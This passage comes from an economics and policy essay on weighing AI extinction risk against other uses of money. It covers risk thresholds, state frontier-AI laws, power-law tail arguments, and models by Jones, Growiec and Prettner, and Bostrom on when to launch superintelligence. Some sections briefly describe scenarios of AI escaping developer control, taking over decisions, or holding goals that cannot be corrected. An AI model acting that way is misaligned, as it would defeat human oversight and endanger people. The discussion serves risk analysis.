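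If we prefer equal risks, and care only about the total number of deaths when we compare outcomes, we must prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. For larger groups, the same reasoning implies that a 1% chance of extinction is better than the certain death of 80 million people, which contradicts Kent's argument.

But the result depends on the risks being independent. If we toss a coin to decide which of the two people dies, each has a 50% risk and there is still exactly one death, so we can share the risk equally without making it more likely that both die. Likewise, if a lottery chose 80 million people from the whole world to die, each person would have a 1% risk, the same as from a 1% chance of extinction. Fairness therefore gives us a reason to prefer the chance of extinction only if we know in advance who the 80 million will be, for example because they all live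 in one poor country.

### What people say they prefer

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Both programmes mean 400 expected deaths, but 78% of people chose the gamble. Keeney's result would lead us to expect this preference, which conflicts with the premise that a gamble is at least as bad as its average cost.

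When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes in terms of lives saved, however, 72% chose the certain option, which would save 200 people. A government that wanted to follow public opinion on gambles with lives would therefore reach opposite decisions depending on which wording it used.

In a 1995 survey by the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, people valued preventing a death on the London Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the roads. The number of people a single Underground accident can kill didn't explain the difference, and the economists found no case for a further premium on large accidents. So the evidence for catastrophe aversion among the public is weaker than the Dutch rule might suggest. But neither survey asked about extinction, and people who consider 30 deaths in one accident no worse than 30 deaths in separate accidents might feel differently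 about 8 billion deaths at once.

### Limits for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues propose such limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be, for example by capping expected fatalities. One advantage is that it measures different dangers in the same unit, so a company wouldn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks that might kill ten people while neglecting a pathogen that might kill millions.

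Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These specify abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that a system must have before the company adds safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that capabilities are a proxy for risk, not a measure of how likely or severe the harm would be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a capability threshold may implicitly set a tolerable level of risk. A company that releases any system below its threshold is accepting some number of expected deaths, whether or not it has calculated it.

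Koessler and colleagues don't propose a numerical limit for AI. They say someone would first have to decide which harms count, over what period and where. They suggest twelve months might suit a company's yearly planning, although a biological weapon can take longer to develop. They also suggest that the limit should probably cover deaths anywhere in the world. If AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the limit should usually apply to the absolute increase.

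A limit on extinction risk that looks strict for one company may be far too loose for the industry, because the risks from each company add up. Sixteen AI developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks. If each of them could impose a separate 1 in a million yearly risk of extinction, the total would be about 16 in a million, or 128,000 expected deaths a year.

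Two years later, numerical risk limits are still rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance even partly in numbers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the board of a single, centralised project set acceptable levels of risk, and notes that American nuclear regulators require fewer than one large core meltdown per 10,000 years. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described most thresholds as qualitative or based on capabilities. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a danger but are hard to enforce consistently.

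*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to produce numbers. For each way of misusing AI, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm of a success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

As a benchmark, they use a California law, SB 53, which treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths, so the two thresholds are roughly consistent. But the law uses these thresholds to define how large a catastrophe is, not to set an acceptable number of expected deaths. If we treated 50 expected deaths a year as the limit, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 160 million would reach it.

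Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks, equivalent to about 4,800 deaths. To bring this below $1 billion, a company would have to cut misusers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They stress that most of the inputs are their own assumptions and that they leave out AI's help to defenders. Almost three quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, which kill very few people.

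For biological weapons, they measure harm in casualties but don't calculate a total, because the evidence is too thin. An attacker has to complete six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If each stage had a 50% chance of success, an attack would succeed about 1.6% of the time. An AI that made the first stage certain would raise this to only 3.1%, because laboratory work and delivery would be as hard as before. But there may be several ways to obtain or spread a pathogen, and a simple product that ignores them underestimates the chance of success.

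Estimates for extinction would be less reliable still. Koessler and colleagues consider this unreliability the main objection to risk thresholds, and for now they want thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, since a lower p could be worth billions of dollars and would be hard to disprove. Setting the limit in advance at least prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Kent also recommended setting limits in advance for physics experiments, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to help check whether it met the limit.

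## When the two counts lead to different decisions

Suppose that extinction is the only harm at stake and that every life has the same price, v. A policy that lowers p by Δ in a population of N prevents N × Δ expected deaths, and the expected cost it avoids is:

v × N × Δ

The expected cost is the expected number of deaths multiplied by a constant, v, so the policy that prevents more expected deaths also avoids more expected cost. This still holds when disasters with survivors are included, provided that deaths are the only harm they cause. The two methods can lead to different decisions only if lives have different prices, if other harms matter, if a large death toll counts for more or less than in proportion to its size, or if the officials are answering different questions.

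### The $10 billion programme against a health programme

The $10 billion safety programme, which lowers p by one in a million, prevents 8,000 expected deaths at $1.25 million each. At $10 million a life, its benefits are worth $80 billion, so it easily passes a worldwide cost-benefit test.

Now suppose a health programme abroad could save one life for every $5,000. With $10 billion it would save 2 million people, 250 times as many. An official who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible would spend all the money on health, while one who asks only whether benefits exceed costs would approve both programmes, since the health programme's benefits come to $20 trillion.

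The officials disagree because they are answering different questions, not because one counts deaths and the other dollars. If the cost-benefit official had only $10 billion, she would compare $80 billion in benefits from AI safety with $20 trillion from health and choose health too. Putting a dollar value on a life also lets her decide when to stop spending. Once the cheap health work is finished, she can't use a count of deaths alone to decide whether to spend $1.25 million per life on AI safety or leave the money with taxpayers.

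To match the health programme, the safety programme would have to lower p by 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 percentage points. But 2 million is more people than malaria kills in three years, so a health programme this large might well run out of people it could save for $5,000 each. At $50,000 a life, it would save 200,000 people, and the safety programme would need to lower p by only 1 in 40,000 to match it.

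Some people think money can buy far more safety than the running example assumes. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, collected estimates of how much a project must reduce existential risk per dollar to deserve funding. The median was 2.17 × 10^(−13). If $10 billion bought safety at that rate, and the rate applied to extinction alone, p would fall by about 1 in 460. Each expected death would then cost about $580 to prevent, far less than under the health programme.

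That median is more than 2,000 times the effect in the running example. Grilo says all such figures are guesses, and this one probably describes the best small projects, not what a government could achieve with $10 billion. Still, the choice between AI safety and health depends much more on how far a dollar lowers p than on whether we count in deaths or money.

### Whose deaths count, and at what price

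The safety programme still fails the test if the American government counts only people in the United States. It prevents 340 expected deaths among the country's 340 million people, a benefit worth $3.4 billion. The health programme does worse, because it saves nobody there. An official who had to fund one of them would choose safety, although the worldwide count favours health by 250 to 1.

She would reach the same decision by counting American deaths instead of dollars, since 340 is more than zero. A national cost-benefit analysis and a worldwide death count differ in both what they count and which population they cover, and here the difference in population changes the decision.

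The two methods do lead to different decisions when lives are priced by income. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average at market exchange rates. If the price of a life is proportional to income, the average life is valued at about $1.7 million, and the safety programme's benefits are about $13 billion, barely more than its cost. If the people the health programme saves have a fiftieth of the average American income, their lives are valued at $200,000 each.

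| What the official counts | Safety programme | Health programme abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented worldwide | 8,000 | 2 million |
| Every life at $10 million | $80 billion | $20 trillion |
| Lives priced in proportion to income | $13 billion | $400 billion |
| Only people in the United States | $3.4 billion | nothing |

The health programme still ranks first when lives are valued according to income, but by 30 to 1 instead of 250 to 1. A smaller health programme that saved 10,000 of the same people would rank below the safety programme, even though it would save more people, because its benefits would be only $2 billion.

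Extinction kills rich and poor alike, while the diseases that are cheapest to prevent mostly kill the poor. Valuing lives by income therefore favours work on extinction over work on those diseases. That valuation is hard to defend when someone else is paying. Poor people spend little on their own safety because they have little money, which is a reason not to charge them for it but doesn't justify saving fewer of them.

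### Harms that do not kill

A count of deaths leaves out any harm that kills no one. Economists have often made the opposite omission, counting lost consumption but not deaths. Martin and Pindyck explain in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* that the standard analysis treats a catastrophe as a loss of consumption, caused by the destruction of capital or a fall in its productivity. In a pandemic, however, most of the damage would be deaths.

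Suppose that spending $10 billion on securing computer systems would lower the chance of a $10 trillion cyberattack by one percentage point, and that the attack would kill nobody directly. The expected benefit is $100 billion, so a cost-benefit analyst would choose this over the safety programme, whose expected benefit is $80 billion. Someone counting deaths would choose the safety programme, which would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. The count could include indirect deaths from the cyberattack, since such a large loss would probably make people poorer and some would die as a result. But those deaths would be hard to estimate, and counting them would still leave out what the survivors had lost.

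American state laws on frontier AI measure harm in both deaths and dollars. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having such laws. California's SB 53 sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

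New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same thresholds. New York's law originally required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

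Because either threshold is enough, the laws can be applied without an exchange rate between lives and money. A chemical attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed none would qualify, and so would an unsupervised model that stole $1.1 billion and hurt nobody. An incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not, even though its total cost would be $1.35 billion if each life were valued at $10 million. Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so we can't divide $1 billion by 50 and treat the resulting $20 million as the value the legislators put on a life.

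The laws also put 51 deaths and 8 billion deaths in the same category. That is reasonable for deciding which risks a company must assess and disclose, but it doesn't help the company divide its safety budget between risks of such different sizes. Congress had not overridden the state laws by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit what states can require of developers, though one of its sponsors wanted stricter state rules to remain in force.

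### Aversion to risk

Removing a 10% risk of extinction prevents ten times as many expected deaths as removing a 1% risk. On the earlier curve for willingness to pay, people would give up 95% of a year's consumption to remove the 10% risk and 64% to remove the 1% risk, only about one and a half times as much. They can't pay ten times as much because that would exceed their consumption for the year. For a change of one in a million, the curve is almost straight and the two methods agree.

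Aversion to large death tolls has the opposite effect. Suppose the badness of an event is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power a. If a is 1, this is the ordinary count, and the health programme is 250 times as good as the safety programme. But the health programme prevents 2 million separate deaths, which get no extra weight under this rule, so the safety programme is better whenever a is above about 1.24. Even mild aversion to catastrophe can therefore reverse the decision, which is uncomfortable because surveys of public attitudes give little support for any particular value of a.

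An official may also want to avoid achieving nothing. The safety programme has only a one in a million chance of preventing extinction, whereas the health programme is almost certain to save many people. She might therefore prefer health even if both programmes prevented the same number of expected deaths. So "risk-averse" is ambiguous here. A risk-averse official would favour safety if she mainly fears bad outcomes for the world, but health if she mainly fears wasting the money.

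### What becomes of the fat tail

Expected deaths can't exceed the population, however fat the tail is. The dismal theorem's infinity disappears because a count of deaths doesn't measure how poor the survivors are.

But the count of expected deaths also gives no extra weight to the last survivors. Suppose p is 1% and a government could spend $10 billion on refuges in which 800,000 people would survive whatever AI did. The refuges would prevent 1% × 800,000, or 8,000, expected deaths, as many as the safety programme. Yet they would remove the risk of extinction from AI, whereas the safety programme would only reduce it from 1% to 0.9999%.

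The example is artificial, because an AI that could kill everyone else could probably find the refuges. Still, most people would presumably prefer one programme to the other, even though the two are equal on a simple count. One reason to prefer the refuges is that the survivors could have descendants. An analyst can allow for this without counting future people directly, by placing a higher value on saving a life when fewer people remain.

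### Grilo's case for preventing smaller disasters

Grilo (2024), in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, gives the last survivors this extra weight and still concludes that it is better to save lives in normal times. Let R be the population at the start of a year divided by the population at the end. If 90% of people die and nobody is born, R is 10. He makes three assumptions:

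- The chance that R is greater than r is r^(−α), which is a power law.
- The benefit of saving a life is proportional to R, so a life is worth ten times as much when only a tenth of the population is left.
- The cost of saving a life is the same whatever R is.

He bases the rule for benefits on a suggestion he attributes to Carl Shulman, that saving a life speeds up humanity's progress by an amount inversely proportional to the population. The assumption about cost is a guess. A terrible year would offer more opportunities to save lives, but preparing to use them would be harder.

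The probability density of R is αR^(−α−1). Multiplying it by the benefit, R, gives:

αR^(−α)

This falls as R rises for any positive α, so the growing value of each life never makes up for the falling probability of the disaster.

Grilo estimated α from a tournament in which forecasters estimated the chances of catastrophes up to 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a 9.05% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance that fewer than 5,000 people would survive, which implies an α of 0.153. The experts' figures were 20% and 6%, for an α of 0.0835. When the population falls to a thousandth of its starting size, the expression above is 35% as high as in normal times on the superforecasters' figures and 56% as high on the experts'. With Grilo's own estimate of the risk of extinction, about 0.1%, the expression is only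 11.5% as high as in normal times.

He also applies the argument to a plain count of deaths in war. With a tail index of 1.6, he concludes that we should spend only 0.00158% as much on wars that are 1,000 times as deadly. He is arguing against a calculation by Christian Ruhl for Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Ruhl supposed that nuclear terrorism could kill 100,000 people and an all-out nuclear war 1 billion, and inferred that preventing the war would be 10,000 times more effective, all else equal.

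Grilo is right that we have to multiply the size of a disaster by its probability before we can use it to make a decision. Ordinary dangers can be very large on this measure. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* estimates that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. AI would have to pose a 1 in 3,200 risk of extinction each year to cause as many expected deaths. The safety programme's 8,000 expected deaths are about 0.3% of the average yearly deaths from these pandemics.

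### The same sum in tenfold steps

Grilo's expression gives the contribution from a slice of R one unit wide. The slice from 2 to 3 covers outcomes from the death of half of humanity to the death of two thirds, while the slice from 1,000 to 1,001 covers only those from 99.9% to 99.9001%. No programme protects against such a narrow range, so it makes more sense to compare ranges in which the population falls by the same proportion, such as R from 1 to 10 and R from 1,000 to 10,000.

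The contribution from a tenfold range starting at R is proportional to R^(1−α), which rises with R whenever α is below 1. Each tenfold range contributes about 7 times as much as the one below it on the superforecasters' figures, and about 5 times as much on Grilo's. On the superforecasters' figures, the range from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore contributes roughly 350 times as much as the range from 1 to 10. On Grilo's, it contributes roughly 115 times as much, which reverses his conclusion without changing his assumptions.

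We can also reverse this result by measuring the share of people left alive, s = 1/R, instead of R. The benefit-weighted density per unit of s is αs^(α−2), which rises as s falls. With the superforecasters' α, it is about 350,000 times as high when a thousandth of humanity is left as when everyone is alive. We can't use this result to decide where to spend money, because its direction depends on whether we measure R or s. Measuring in tenfold steps gives the same answer for both.

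The tournament figures are still not a good guide to severe catastrophes. A power law drawn through two points implies that about 71% of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least nine tenths of it, which is hard to believe.

If the tail index for war deaths really is 1.6, smaller wars still deserve more attention, though by a factor of 63 instead of 63,000. Wars 1,000 times as deadly would contribute about 1.6% as much to expected deaths per tenfold range of war size. But the studies of whole wars described earlier put the index at about 0.5 to 0.7. A figure of 1.6 looks more like the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one, and Grilo may have confused the two. With an index of 0.6, each tenfold range contributes about 2.5 times as much as the one below it.

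The largest events also account for most expected deaths in Grilo's own work on disease. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) found that 94% of expected deaths from epidemics come from those that kill at least 0.1% of the world's population in a year.

### Cotton-Barratt's objection

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written on defences against extinction, replied that Grilo's result depends heavily on the power law. If everyone dies, R is infinite, and the probability of that outcome under a power law is zero. Extinction enters the calculation only because Grilo counts a population of fewer than 5,000 as extinct.

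Cotton-Barratt also thinks a powerful new technology could easily produce a dragon king, one of the outsized events discussed earlier. He finds Grilo's tiny estimates of yearly risk believable for the world as it is now, but expects almost all of the risk of extinction to come from such a technology. We have no data on catastrophes that large, so he considers it prudent to worry about a mechanism we can't rule out.

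Grilo answered that tails can also fall faster than a power law, as they seem to for solar storms. In his data on conflicts, a dragon king appears where yearly deaths are between about 0.01% and 0.1% of the population, just before the steep drop described earlier. He therefore thinks a power law is a decent compromise. He says that anyone who supposes dragon kings are large enough to make catastrophes the priority would be assuming the conclusion.

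That is a fair reply about war, but Grilo's own estimates support Cotton-Barratt on AI. Grilo puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year, or 0.05 expected deaths a year. He puts the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, almost all of it from advanced AI, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths, or about 100,000 a year. He didn't get the 0.1% from a curve fitted to past disasters, and he can use it to compare AI safety with health without one.

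He needs to know how much of the risk $10 billion would remove. To match the health programme's 2 million lives, it would have to remove a quarter of the risk if p is 0.1%, but only a fortieth if p is 1% and a four-hundredth if p is 10%. Someone who shares Grilo's estimate of p can therefore reasonably prefer the health programme, because removing a quarter of the risk from AI with $10 billion would be difficult.

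## Counting the deaths that AI might prevent

The health programme treats diseases that doctors already know how to treat. AI might eventually save far more people by helping researchers cure cancer and heart disease or slow ageing. An official should subtract those lives from the expected deaths.

The deaths that AI might prevent are hard to count because everyone now alive will die anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI killed everyone tomorrow, 8 billion people would die prematurely. The same people would all die even if nobody ever built it, most of them within 80 years, so extinction would not add to the number of deaths among people now alive.

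If we count only the deaths within a fixed period, the answer depends on the length of the period. Suppose that AI either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or halves the death rate. Over one year, halving the death rate prevents 31 million deaths, so AI reduces the expected number of deaths if p is below about 0.4%. Over ten years it prevents 310 million, and the threshold for p rises to about 4%.

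Counting lost years of life avoids this problem. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, immediate extinction would mean a loss of 320 billion life-years, and a p of 1% would mean an expected loss of 3.2 billion. Changing the unit also affects other comparisons. If the health programme mainly saves young children with 60 years ahead of them, its 2 million lives amount to 120 million life-years. The safety programme's 8,000 expected lives amount to 320,000, so the health programme saves 375 times as many life-years, compared with 250 times as many lives.

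A drawback of counting life-years is that saving an 80-year-old counts for much less than saving a child, even though old people don't necessarily value their remaining time any less. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But we need some measure of how much longer people live to compare the possibility that AI kills everyone with the possibility that it lets them live longer.

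### Growth, longer lives and a one-time risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind his 2024 article, starts with a model in which AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. People should keep running the AI until:

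v = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American, who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000. If the risk is 1% a year, the right-hand side is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, and they should never start because v is already higher than that. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

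If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, when people should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and by then the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. That takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

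Poorer people should accept more risk in this model. The same formula gives someone who consumes half as much as the average American a v of 2.5. That person would want to run the AI for a while even at a risk of 2% a year.

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start, which is closer to p. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year if everyone survives the initial risk. The largest acceptable risk is:

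1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI, if people survive)

With a coefficient of 2, utility in each year is 7 − 1/c. Summed over all future years with Jones's discounting, welfare is 325 without AI and about 342 with it. Growth that is five times as fast raises welfare by only 5%, so people should accept a risk of at most 4.9%.

Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, so life expectancy doubles to 200 years. Welfare rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but did not raise growth, the acceptable risk would still be about 26%.

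| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When the coefficient is 2, even unlimited consumption, starting immediately, justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because utility can't rise above 7 however rich people become. The value of longer lives has no such limit here. Jones writes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change people's chances of being alive.

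The result also depends on the discount rate. When Jones gives later years much more weight, the 7.1% falls to 3.1%, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. But with the lower death rate, the 30.4% rises to 91.2%. Much of the benefit behind the 91.2% figure goes to people who aren't yet born, because the model fixes the birth rate, so the population grows faster forever when people live longer. Jones also tries a version with the same number of births every year and no discounting, in which doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

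He also points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### A planner who would pay to remove the risk

Jones assumes that the danger is over once people have survived the launch. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider dangers that might come later. They divide the path to disaster into four steps: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (with probability p₁), it takes over the main decisions (p₂), and its goals either conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃) or are good at first but can't be corrected when something goes wrong (p₄). The total probability of disaster is:

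p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a 50% chance, the total is about 19%. This includes permanent disempowerment, so it is higher than p.

An AI that takes over could kill people without being hostile to them. For example, it might pursue a definition of human welfare that leaves out fresh water, and do no harm until it invents a way to divert the water to other uses. Or it might run the whole economy well for decades and then stop working, by which time nobody remembers how to manage without it.

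Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who maximises humanity's welfare. They expect an economy run by AI to grow 20–30% a year, about as fast as computing hardware has improved, compared with 1.75% without such AI. They find that a planner with a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1 would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. With a coefficient of 1 or less, the gains from growth can outweigh the risk, although the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it.

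An example with their utility function shows why. Suppose people consume ten times what they need to survive, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and AI raises growth to 20%. With a coefficient of 2, the planner would accept at most a 4.5% chance of immediate extinction for this growth. If AI is coming anyway, the planner would give up about half of all consumption forever to remove a 1% chance of extinction, because consumption would grow so fast that people would soon hardly miss what they gave up. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept up to a 74% chance of extinction, but would still give up about 12% of consumption forever to remove a 1% chance.

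Discounting produces even stranger results when extinction comes later. On the same numbers, the planner with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between 40 years of rapid growth followed by certain extinction and a future with no AI and no extinction. With a coefficient of 2, the growth would have to last about 156 years. Few people would want a planner to make the 40-year trade for them, which is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for decisions about extinction.

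Growiec and Prettner's welfare function has no term for longer lifespans, the factor that made the biggest difference in Jones's model. Their planner is therefore more cautious than one who expects AI to cure diseases.

### The 97% break-even risk

Bostrom leaves consumption aside and asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people now alive. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose that launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately. If people have L₀ years left without it and L₁ years left if the launch succeeds, launching raises their life expectancy when:

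(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀

or, rearranged:

x < 1 − L₀/L₁

He takes L₀ to be 40 years. For L₁, he assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing, so that everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% break-even risk comes almost entirely from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the break-even risk would be 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that everyone receives the treatments. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. If only one person in a hundred did, the break-even risk would be about 25%, and the other 99 would bear the same risk for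 no benefit.

Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The 97% is the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and he has said that it would be highly misleading to read it as an acceptable level of risk. The simple model leaves out how the benefits are shared and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fortieth. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even though their life expectancy would stay the same.

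One critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under the model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then exactly as good as certainly killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, but it leaves 240 million people who could have descendants, so anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse.

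Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing a technology to develop, even with the same expected results. He added that the second deal gives people very unequal lives, which some would object to even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. These replies explain why the second deal seems worse than the first, but they don't make the first acceptable. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress also does less to defend a company that decides to launch.

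In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of every person, since requiring that would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy strengthens his point, because a surgeon who thinks an operation would raise a patient's life expectancy still has to ask the patient, who may refuse.

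Häggström also doubts that people care most about life expectancy. He guesses that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But if he's right, launching AI based on Bostrom's calculation would mean overruling people for their own good.

Other critics object that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a few people controlled superintelligence and kept everyone else in servitude for centuries, a count of life-years would make this look like a success.

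### Building now or later

The comparison so far has been between launching superintelligence and never launching it. People could also launch it later, which makes the case for haste much weaker. Never building it would deprive everyone of the chance of a much longer life, whereas a one-year delay would deprive only the people who die during that year, and might make the launch safer for everyone else.

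Bostrom's timing model compares these two effects. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. Write r for that rate of decline, m₀ for the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ for the death rate after a successful launch. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

In his model, m₀ is 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, and m₁ is 0.07%. The table gives his formula's results for several rates of progress.

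| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

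Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly falls at all, they gain little by waiting. Even on the best date, the risk can still be large. If it starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best date under the formula is about nine years away, when the chance of extinction is still 32%.

However, the model exaggerates how many deaths a short wait would cause. At a death rate of 2.5%, 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million who actually die. The model's figure is too high because Bostrom assumes that everyone is equally likely to die each year, whereas most people die when they are old. The average of 40 remaining years of life may be right, but relatively few of the deaths come in the next few years.

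This changes the best date a lot. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should initially aim for a risk of about 6%, not 19%. The target would rise slowly as the present population aged. If the risk began at 20%, they should wait years instead of eight months.

The choice of death rate matters for small risks too. With Bostrom's death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers p by at least about 2.4 percentage points, which is impossible if p is only 1%. With the actual death rate, it needs to lower p by at least about 0.7 points. If we count only the life-years of people now alive, a year of research that cut p from 1% to 0.2% would therefore be worth waiting for, but one that cut it to 0.9% would not.

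### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds several refinements to the timing model. One is discounting, which means giving less weight to years in the distant future. Discounting favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of a 1,400-year life while the risk of dying soon matters almost as much as before. The effect can reverse if superintelligence would also make life much better, because people who discount the future want the better life to begin soon.

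He also allows for each extra year being worth less as a life gets longer. Drawing on studies of how people trade off length of life, he assumes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74. This makes people slightly more cautious. If we apply the same power to the simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 93%.

Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. With Bostrom's formulas and his death rate of 2.5%, the best delay changes as follows when we add each assumption to the ones above it:

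| Assumption | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All life-years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after a successful launch | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | about 1 year | about 8.5 years |

We have little evidence about the rate of safety progress, and it probably won't be constant. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers build a system that is ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. This advice depends on developers being able to stop at that point, and he acknowledges that competition may leave the leading company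 with only a few months to spare.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI would advance more suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

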